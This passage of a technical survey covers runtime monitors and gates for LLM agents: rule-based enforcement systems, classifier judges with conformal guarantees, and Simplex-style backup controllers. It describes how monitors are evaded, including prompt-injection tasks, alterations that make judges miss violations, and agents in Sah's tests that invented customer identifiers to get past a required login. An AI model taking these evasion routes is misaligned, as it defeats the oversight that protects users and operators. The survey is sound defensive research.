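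The gate itself is the required state machine. If a finite trace is a good prefix, the gate allows every event because it is transparent. Otherwise, soundness ensures that it stops at the first irreparable violation.

The argument works only if soundness requires every infinite trace the gate allows to satisfy P. Ray's written definition is weaker, since it rules out only violations that show up in a finite trace. The confirmation rule has no such violations, so under that definition a gate that allowed everything would enforce it, and the theorem would be false. With the stronger requirement, the theorem holds, and a gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule because it cannot hold back a payment as an edit automaton would.

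The transfer cap satisfies the theorem. Its state machine keeps a running total for each pair of recipient and day:

| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Stored total afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 to the printing firm on Monday | 700 | Allow | 700 |
| 400 to the printing firm on Monday | 1,100 | Block | 700 |
| 400 to the caterer on Monday | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 400 to the printing firm on Tuesday | 400 | Allow | 400 |

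The third and fourth transfers each start a new total, so the gate never has to reset a total at midnight, but it needs a trusted clock to supply the date.

The personal-data rule also satisfies the theorem, but only if the gate's test for personal data is never wrong.

Ray also assumes that a blocked call has no effect on the outside world. This assumption excludes policies that forbid the intervention itself, such as the rule that the assistant must log out of the bank before it stops. Real refusals take time and influence what the agent proposes next, which strongly affects whether it finishes its task.

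### Whether a rule set can ever fire

An employer with a long list of rules would want to know that each rule can block something. A rule with a mistake in its condition might never fire, and a few tests could easily miss this. Ray proves that no algorithm can determine, for every rule set, whether each rule can block something if the policy language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero.

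The proof uses the fact that a machine with two such counters, called a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. For any Minsky machine, we can write a policy whose state machine executes one of the Minsky machine's instructions at each "tick" event. The policy forbids the tick that would make the machine halt. The policy can therefore block an event if and only if the machine eventually halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether a policy ever blocks anything would solve the halting problem.

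Enforcing the same policy is easy, because the gate only has to execute one instruction per tick and block the tick that would halt the machine.

Ray then describes a restricted language in which an algorithm can always answer the question. Counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount of the proposed action, with a fixed number, but never with another counter. Rules about one recipient cannot depend on what happens to another.

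Under these restrictions, a total that exceeds a cap of 1,000 can never come back down, so the algorithm can treat all totals above 1,000 as a single value. Recipients also don't affect each other, so the algorithm can determine whether any total can exceed the cap by following one recipient alone. This leaves a finite number of situations to search. The number can be exponential in the size of the rule set, but the algorithm doesn't have to store all the situations at once, so the problem is in PSPACE.

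The language can express the transfer cap, limits on the number of actions per day, a required login before access to data, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. The read-then-send rule has the same form as this ban. The language cannot express a rule that refunds to a customer may never exceed the customer's payments, because that rule compares two totals. If the language allowed such comparisons in general, the difference between two rising counters could act as a counter that can fall, and the question could become undecidable again.

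A richer language may therefore have a gate that correctly enforces every rule set, but no tool that fully checks every rule set for mistakes, though its users could still prove facts about their own rules. A tool that checks every rule set can exist for the restricted language, but it would show only that a rule can block something, not that it blocks the right things. The evidence for the restricted language is a written proof, supplemented by a script that compares the simplified analysis with the full one for caps of at most three and traces of at most five events. Ray describes the script as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

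### Four enforcement systems

In AgentSpec, developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action or recording it in a log. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds per rule. Ray classifies AgentSpec as a gate covered by the theorem above, provided the conditions have exact answers.

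Kamath and colleagues object that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the state of the tools. For example, an online shop may want its agent to show an order only to the customer who placed it, but a rule cannot check this if the agent's earlier calls don't include the customer's identity. A gate can therefore enforce its rules perfectly and still miss a policy that the rules cannot express.

Their own system, Agent-C, lets rules query this state through functions that the tool's developers provide. For example, a rule can allow the agent to retrieve an order only if it has already successfully looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and adds the proposed call to the trace. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then checks whether the longer trace complies with the rules.

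If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C has the model generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty call and sample again, with penalties that discourage the same mistake. Commercial providers do not share the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C sends their models the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

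*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent does anything. A language model first writes a plan as a graph, with tool calls on the edges and conditions that determine which edge to follow. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove that every call in the plan has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it complies with the policy. For example, the system rejects an airline plan that looks up a reservation, finds that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it, because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown.

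Some plans still fail the check after several repairs, and agents do not always follow their plans. Soteria therefore also has an ordinary gate, which checks each call against the same specifications. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is for agents that type commands into a terminal. The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do, since a single line may start a script that reads a dozen files and contacts a server. Tether therefore runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system, while a proxy holds back network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command has tried to do, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both. Tether can therefore delay a command's effects, which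 gates on irreversible calls cannot do.

Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes the label on when data moves. Suppose the office assistant uploads a report, copies the salary file over the report and then repeats the upload. Both uploads use the same command, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report has become sensitive. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether passes the first file's label to the second, whether or not any data moved between them. This causes some false alarms, but Tether does not miss flows between the files it tracks.

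Tether's policies are written in Lean, the language Cai and colleagues used for their proof checker, and the people who write them can prove facts about them. For example, they can prove that a policy never permits network access after the agent reads a sensitive file, which is close to the read-then-send rule. Sistla and colleagues have also proved general facts about the policy language, such as that the order of the rules makes no difference. They have no such proof for the step that translates operating system requests into actions like "copy" and "upload". They tested that step by *fuzzing*, running it on large numbers of generated inputs.

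| System | Policy language | What the guarantee covers | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response | The rules, if their conditions have exact answers | The conditions and the code that applies them |
| Agent-C | Order, arguments and results of calls, and the state of tools | Every tool call that runs | Specification, translation into logic, solver, state queries |
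| Soteria | Logical formulas about the trace, and contracts for each tool | Every tool call that runs, and every path of a fully verified plan | Specifications, contracts, Dafny, gate |
| Tether | Labels and rules in Lean | Facts that the author proves about the policy, and enforcement on observed actions | Operating system kernel, tracing, file system layer, proxy, translation into actions, Lean |

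The developers measured different things, so the results do not amount to a ranking:

| System | Test | Compliance | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Kamath and colleagues' tests with open models | 82.27% on average, compared with 37.79% without a gate | 37.39% of retail tasks completed with Qwen3-32B, compared with 25.52% without a gate |
| Agent-C | The same tests | 100% | 53.31% of the same retail tasks completed |
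| Soteria | 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models | 100%, compared with at most 93% for other methods | On average, 1.7 times the task success of the best other method |
| Tether | Recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents | Blocked every attack within its scope | False alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs |

### What "100% conformance" covers

For Soteria, He and colleagues define conformance as every call satisfying its tool's contract and the whole trace satisfying the policy specifications. The gate checks the same specifications before each call, so any failure to conform would point to a bug in the gate or a tool that broke its contract. Full conformance is therefore good evidence that the gate works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the specifications are right, which depends on how well people translated the airline's or shop's written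 policy.

The specifications also cover only part of that policy. He and colleagues went through the written policies clause by clause to make sure they had covered every rule on database changes that a gate can enforce by checking tool calls. Such a gate cannot enforce rules about what the agent may tell a customer. Agent-C does not check replies either. When the model writes one instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks only whether the session may end at that point. An agent with 100% conformance could therefore promise a refund that the shop will not pay.

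Agent-C's language can express obligations, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. The gate can block calls that break a rule but, as with the confirmation rule, it cannot make the model issue a call it never proposes. If the model tries to end the session with a file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status, and the file stays open.

The qualification "within its scope" is important for Tether. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks through systems Tether does not trace, such as databases and background services, although they explain that Tether can detect these interactions and block them altogether. They also exclude attacks that break no data-flow rule, presumably including a coding agent deliberately writing a subtly wrong calculation into a program it is supposed to edit.

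An agent can also follow every rule and still fail at its task. With Agent-C, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, reached 100% conformance but completed 75.2% of its tasks.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in narrow domains as "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, because it comes from two studies of AgentSpec and Agent-C. That rating is fair for the measurements. But the claim that a correct gate enforces its specification rests on logic, so more benchmarks would add little support for it. More benchmarks would help show whether the implementations are correct and how often agents can still complete their tasks.

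### False alarms when the history is missing

Rules that refer to earlier events need a record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the record is poor. They wrote five general rules in a *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. They applied the rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agent.

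One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, contains ordinary office tasks and versions of them in which an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. Each attack in the other benchmark, STAC, is a chain of calls that look harmless individually. The rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%.

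The false alarms arise mainly because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The condition "with an earlier approval" is therefore never met, and each rule flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. False alarms were most common in the banking tasks, where moving money is routine. The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks in those tasks, but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which seldom involve payments, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

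For STAC, three monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same 347 chains, so a better monitor would not have helped. The step that sorts tool calls into categories was more fragile. Its first version treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, and found them in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Before the correction, even a verified monitor would have given the same wrong answers, so the sorting step belongs in the trusted computing base.

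Rules that used more of the record, such as where the agent had found a payee's details, were better at telling attacks from harmless runs. They also made the record a target, because an attacker may be able to write some of its text. Kekatos and colleagues found that tying each detail to the lookup that produced it fixed the weakness they had tested, without causing more false alarms.

They consider a false alarm rate of 29.3% too high for a gate but acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review. The rate also measures only how often a rule fires. A replay cannot show whether an agent would have found another way to complete the task after being blocked.

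### How blocking changes task success

In live tests, gates have both raised and lowered the number of tasks that agents complete. Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with gpt-4o-mini. Adding four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 15 new runs per task.

Gates can raise the success rate because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A wrong cancellation makes the task impossible to complete correctly, but if a gate blocks it, the agent can still do the right thing. The results support this explanation. On the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened at least once, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

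The gates added little in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools themselves block forbidden changes. One gate, which checks whether a cancellation is allowed, was right all 161 times it fired and produced nearly all of the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues regard this as suggestive because they did not repeat the test and the improvement could be as small as 0.4 percentage points.

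*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agents ran on two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of the calls that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely. They rarely recovered after a call was blocked. GPT-OSS-20B did so 21% of the time in the simpler tasks, and the recovery rate in complex retail tasks was close to zero. Conversations also became longer and more expensive.

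Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their survey because it contradicts the common assumption that stopping each unsafe action leads to safe completion of the task. They rate its certainty as Very Low because it comes from one study in a narrow domain and nobody has replicated the figures. A success rate below 5% also does not show how much blocking reduced safe completion unless it is compared with the same models' safe completion rate without a gate, since small models fail many tasks anyway.

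Dantas and colleagues explain the poor recovery with a hypothesis of their own, which none of the studies in their survey has tested. A model learns mostly from examples in which its actions go through, so a refusal puts it in an unfamiliar situation. There it is more likely to make a mistake, which leads to another refusal. If the model makes an error at each step with probability ε, the expected number of errors over T steps would normally grow in proportion to Tε, but it can grow in proportion to T²ε when errors lead to further unfamiliar situations.

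In Kamath and colleagues' retail tests with Qwen3-32B as the agent, AgentSpec and Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules, but DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output, lowered it to 9.57%. These results are consistent with the idea that precise rules help, and that having the model look for a permitted call immediately after a block helps further, although the three systems also differ in other ways.

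Finding the next permitted call may not be enough if an earlier action has already made the task impossible. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old flight before discovering that the policy forbids booking the new one. A gate that checks one call at a time would allow the cancellation because it breaks no rule. Soteria's plans are meant to catch such problems before the first call, and He and colleagues report task success rates 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best other method, depending on the model and benchmark.

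## Guarantees when the monitor is a classifier that makes mistakes

Rule-based gates enforce their rules without error as long as every condition gets a correct yes-or-no answer. Simple code can compare an address with a list of approved ones, but it can't reliably apply the personal-data rule, because whether an email contains personal data depends on what the text means. For example, "the customer on Mill Lane who broke her hip" identifies someone without giving a name or a number. The employer therefore needs a *judge*, a classifier (often another language model) that estimates whether a proposed action violates the policy. Because the judge can be wrong, any guarantee about a gate that uses one has to be about probabilities.

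### Two kinds of error

In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Such a gate has two error rates:

> miss rate = the probability that the gate allows a proposal, given that it violates the policy
>
> false-block rate = the probability that the gate blocks a proposal, given that it complies

Soundness would require a miss rate of zero, and transparency a false-block rate of zero. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

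The two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 emails to unapproved addresses, of which 100 contain personal data, and the gate has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 10%. The gate lets through 5 emails that leak personal data, correctly blocks 95, and wrongly blocks 990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked emails are therefore harmless, although the judge is right at least 90% of the time on both kinds of email.

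### The best possible trade-off

Suppose a judge gives only three scores, and the employer knows how often each occurs:

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 20%. Blocking a random fraction of the medium-scoring emails gives intermediate rates; for example, blocking half of them gives a miss rate of 17.5% and a false-block rate of 12.5%.

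Statisticians call the ratio in the last column the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many violations the gate catches for each compliant email it blocks, adjusted for the size of the two groups. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that if the gate blocks emails in order of this ratio, highest first, no other rule with the same miss rate blocks fewer compliant emails. A rule that let some high-ratio emails through would have to make up for the missed violations by blocking emails with a lower ratio, and so would block more compliant ones.

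Ray applies the result to gates. For a given set of information available before an action takes effect, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and no wrapper using the same information can go below it. Code that rescales the score or asks the judge to reconsider its own score cannot help unless it adds new information.

A second judge may add information if the gate has used only one judge's score, because a score discards most of what is in the email. But no number of judges reading the email can beat the best possible rule based on its full text. Ray averaged the judges' scores and measured the result by *AUC*, the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant item (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The average of three judges reached 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three, but Ray did not test whether the difference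 could be due to chance.

More context doesn't always help a particular model, although it can't make the best possible rule worse. Ray built 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output, which had no authority to give it. A judge that reads only the call cannot tell the cases apart. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal scores in every pair.

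There are also computational limits, because filtering text by its meaning is undecidable in general. Ray attributes this result to Glukhov and colleagues (2023).

### How misses accumulate

A miss rate that looks small for one action can be large for a whole task. If the assistant proposes a violation at each of H steps, and the gate misses each one independently with probability β, then:

> probability of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − β)^H

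With a miss rate of 1% and 50 steps, the probability that at least one violation gets past the monitor is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. This assumes the assistant attempts a violation at every step, perhaps because an attacker has taken control of it. If only 2% of its proposals were violations, independently at each step, the probability would be about 1%.

Misses are unlikely to be independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that each step of an agent depends on the context left by earlier steps, so standard statistical methods that assume independent samples do not apply directly. Even without independence, the chance of at least one miss in 50 violating steps is at most the sum of the chances for each step, which is 50 × 1% = 50%. It could be as low as 1% if the judge either catches all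 50 emails or misses all 50, but then all 50 get past the judge in one task in a hundred.

The same uncertainty affects a gate that blocks an email when either of two judges flags it. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the gate misses 1%. Ray shows that without independence, the gate's miss rate can be anything from 0% to 10%. If each judge also blocks 10% of compliant emails, the gate blocks between 10% and 20% of them. Adding the second judge therefore cannot reduce false blocks and may not catch any more violations.

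Bensalem and colleagues warn that using different language models gives only partial protection against shared failures, because leading models are trained on much of the same data. They give a bound for a system with three safety layers, each responsible for a different kind of hazard. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three work with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however their failures are related. For example, if each layer works with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 97%.

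### Turning examples into a guarantee

All of this assumes that the employer knows the miss rate, but in practice the employer has to estimate it from examples of violations. *Conformal* methods use these examples to set a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming anything about how the judge works. The argument for the personal-data rule goes as follows.

1. The employer collects n emails that violate the rule, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
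2. We assume that these emails and the next violating email are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source have this property.
3. The new email's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. (Ties between scores can only make the gate more cautious.)
4. The employer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores. The gate misses the new email only if its score falls below the threshold, which puts it among the k lowest of all n + 1. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1).
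5. To keep the miss rate at or below a target τ, the employer chooses the largest whole number k that is no greater than (n + 1)τ. If that number is 0, no score can serve as the threshold, and the gate has to block everything.

For instance, with 99 examples and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. The next violation then gets through with probability at most 5/100.

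The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the judge, so a judge that assigns scores at random gets the same guarantee as an excellent one. The two differ in their false-block rates, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Ray extends the guarantee to a task of H steps by dividing the permitted risk δ equally among them. If the miss rate at each step is at most δ/H, adding up the probabilities shows that a violation gets through with probability at most δ. This step does not require independence, but it makes the target for each step very strict. Suppose the employer wants at most a 5% risk over 20 steps:

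> target per step = 5% / 20 = 0.25%
>
> (n + 1) × 0.0025 ≥ 1, so n ≥ 399

With fewer than 399 violating examples, the gate must block everything. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single leak that the judge scores as harmless can make the gate block nearly every email. An office probably does not have records of 399 real leaks, and made-up examples may not be exchangeable with real ones.

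Ray also describes a version that treats each complete task as one example, which avoids the division by H. By the same arithmetic, a 5% target then requires only 19 recorded tasks. This version relies on the stronger assumption that whole tasks are exchangeable, and someone has to label every violation in the recorded tasks.

### What the average hides

The conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the employer might have collected, so any particular set can produce a gate with a higher miss rate. With 399 independent examples and no tied scores, the average miss rate is 0.25%, but a given gate has a 37% chance of exceeding that rate and a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.75%.

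A stronger guarantee limits this risk. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims to keep the miss rate below the target with a stated probability over the calibration data, such as 95%. A gate that uses the lowest score as its threshold would need 1,197 independent examples for this, instead of 399. The paper's method leaves the model unchanged and searches for a system prompt (the judge's standing instructions) that meets the target while letting through as much harmless traffic as possible. Such a search has to account for the number of prompts it tries, because the best of many may look good by luck.

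The guarantee also averages over kinds of violation. Suppose 90% of leaks are in the body of an email, where the gate misses 1%, and 10% are in attachments, where it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 5%, which meets a 5% target even though the gate lets through about two in five attachment leaks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) raises this problem for tool calls, where an attacker gains more by changing a payment's account number than by changing its description. It proposes calibrating separately for each role a field can play in a call. The employer then needs enough violating examples for every role.

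### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

Ray's preprint of July 2026 shows how much the number of examples matters. Twenty-three judges, including small open models and large commercial ones, scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. The 97 ordinary user tasks counted as compliant, and the 35 goals planted by an attacker counted as violations. Ray repeatedly split the items into halves, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. The target applied to a single action, so Ray did not divide it by the number of steps.

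At the 5% target, every judge had to block everything because there were too few violations. Each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 of the 35, and a 5% target needs at least 19, since (18 + 1) × 0.05 is still below 1. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the 23 judges.

The 10% target needs only nine violations, but with 17 or 18 the threshold is still the lowest score in the half. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the gate missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant instructions. One low-scoring violation is enough to cause this much overblocking, and several of the planted goals contained nothing to show that an attacker had written them. The judges were also given only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation or the tool call, so they had less information than a real gate would.

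A judge with 7 billion parameters did much better on a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls. At the same 10% target, its miss rate was 6.4% and its false-block rate was 3%. The false-block rate therefore depends heavily on the examples.

Small samples also make it hard to confirm that a gate meets its target miss rate. The study covered 92 combinations of judge and target. In 24, the gate blocked everything. In 26, the data showed with reasonable confidence that the miss rate was within the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the target, but the true rate could have been above it.

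### Blocking changes what comes next

Ray also tested a complete agent on AgentDojo's tasks while an attacker tried to redirect it. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. The gates used judges from the same model family.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
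| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The drop from 45 successful attacks to 4 is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 45 to 30 could be. Neither threshold came from the conformal procedure, so the runs show how these two gates performed but do not certify either one. The runs also do not show that the smaller judge is better, because its gate blocked many more calls.

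Much of the work was lost without preventing a successful attack. In AgentDojo's "workspace" tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of the calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

To see whether blocking changed the agent's behaviour, Ray reran 389 episodes in pairs, once with a gate and once without. In the comparison for the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can redirect an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of these cases may be random variation, since the same 389 episodes without any gate produced 45 successful attacks in one run and 38 in another.

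The logical argument for feedback does not depend on these counts. Ray proves that ungated logs and fixed scores cannot, in general, determine the best trade-off between safety and blocking once the gate is on. The argument compares two assistants that each propose to email a customer list to a marketing firm. If the gate allows the email, both go on to harmless work. If the gate blocks it, one gives up, while the other may try to send the list again in a form that the judge cannot tell from a harmless email. The two assistants therefore produce identical logs and judge scores without a gate, but only the second needs further blocking when the gate is on.

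Agents found such routes in Sah's airline and retail tests, where most of the tasks they completed unsafely involved made-up customer identifiers, which the models used to get past a required login. If a block prompts new kinds of violation, examples collected without a gate are no longer exchangeable with the cases the gate will handle, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

If the employer knows how an assistant responds to blocking, the gate can take it into account. Ray works through a small model in which an assistant makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, one more:

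| First score | How often | Chance that the first proposal violates the policy | Chance that the retry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

All retries get the same low score, so the gate can identify the dangerous ones only if it stores the first score. A gate that blocks only high scores lets a violation through in 36% of episodes. Two thirds of these violations are retries after a block, which would not appear in a log of episodes run without a gate.

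If at most 5% of episodes may end in a violation, the best gate with a memory blocks 0.551 compliant proposals per episode on average. A gate that uses only the current score and whether the proposal is a retry blocks 0.863, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.137. The best gate always blocks high-scoring proposals and the retries that follow them. In about 65% of episodes, chosen at random at the start, it also blocks low-scoring first proposals but lets their retries through.

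Nobody has such a table for a real assistant. The employer can instead test the assistant with the gate switched on, but this measures the gate only at the threshold used in the test. Changing the threshold may change the assistant's behaviour again, and so may a new version of the model. Bensalem and colleagues note that after a model change, the probabilities have to be estimated from new runs.

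### Predicting violations several steps ahead

A monitor can estimate where the whole execution is heading instead of judging each action separately. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does this with a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The developers then record runs of the robot and count how often each state follows another. The robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of about 17%. The developers add one to the count of every physically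 possible transition so that they don't treat a rare event as impossible. While the robot works, the monitor looks up the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state from its current one, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

The guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. With enough recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the predicted probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Unlike a conformal guarantee, which limits the number of violations that get past the monitor, it limits the error in a prediction. A 10-point margin is wide, since a robot with a predicted 95% chance of staying safe may have only an 85% chance.

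Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for this guarantee. Their driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker version, which treats transitions absent from the recorded runs as impossible. They deliberately used only 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee covers none of the monitors in the experiments.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover a danger that depends on something the states leave out, such as how full the pot is, because the Markov chain would then be the wrong model. Wang and colleagues also recorded their runs in advance and did not update the model while the monitor was in use, so the model may not describe how the robot behaves after an intervention.

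The measured results are still informative. In the household tests, the robot's model was GPT-4o-mini, and the monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop if it is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

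Warning the robot preserved much more useful work than stopping it at the same threshold, but left over five times as many unsafe outcomes.

In simulated driving, earlier warnings came with false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no alarms in safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one scenario only a hundredth of a second ahead. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe drive.

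### When someone alters what the judge reads

A conformal guarantee assumes that future violations resemble the calibration examples. An attacker has every reason to make them different. Ray considers an attacker who can alter the material the judge reads, within some limit, while the action itself and its effects stay the same. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted alteration can cause, at any threshold. If the employer calibrated the gate without an attacker to a risk of δ over H steps, then:

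> probability that a violation gets through ≤ min(1, δ + H × η)

This follows from the earlier sum, because the miss rate at each step is now at most δ/H + η. For the 5% target over 20 steps, an η of 1% raises the bound to 25%, and an η of 4.75% raises it to 100%, at which point it guarantees nothing.

If the employer could prove that η is small, a stricter calibration would restore the original guarantee. With an η of 0.1%, the employer would calibrate to 0.15% per step instead of 0.25%, which would require at least 666 violating examples. If η is 0.25% or more, this method can provide the guarantee only by blocking everything.

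The measured effects are far above that limit. Ray tested one fixed alteration on 11 judges, with the blocking threshold at 0.5. It raised the miss rate of eight judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Adding a second judge may not help much. On 34 violations that Ray had selected because a judge normally flagged them, a single alteration made two judges miss the violation at the same time in 41% of cases.

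Such tests can show that η is large but not that it is small, because an attacker may find an alteration that nobody tried. According to Ray, proving an upper limit on η for changes to a text's wording is an open problem. Until it is solved, the employer can reduce the risk by keeping untrusted text away from the judge where possible and using exact rules where they are available. The transfer cap, for example, needs only the amount, the recipient and the date, so altering the judge's input has no effect on it.

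## Monitors with a backup controller in aircraft, vehicles and robots

When a gate blocks an email from the office assistant, nothing gets worse while the model generates an alternative. Physical systems seldom have such a harmless default. An aircraft keeps moving after its controller stops, and a monitor can control the commands but only observe the motion. The monitor therefore has to switch to another controller instead of just halting the one whose commands it rejects.

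Engineers call the combination of a monitor and a backup controller *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between a main controller that nobody has fully verified and the machine it controls. The filter replaces any command that would endanger the system and passes the rest through unchanged. The main controller can be a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a person.

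### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the *Simplex* architecture. It pairs a main controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a *backup controller* simple enough for engineers to prove safe. A monitor watches the state of the system and can trigger a switch that gives control to the backup.

The backup controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery drone's main controller might plan routes across a city while its backup can only descend and land.

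The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In their terms, the car is in the *constraint set*, the states that satisfy the rule now, but not in the *safe set*, the states from which a given controller will satisfy the rule forever.

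Write S for the safe set of the backup controller. Suppose the system is in state x when the monitor checks it. If the monitor does not switch now, its next chance comes at the next check, and the backup may need a moment longer to take effect. Write R(x) for all the states the system could reach in that time, whatever the main controller does. The monitor follows one rule:

> leave the main controller in charge only if every state in R(x) is in S.

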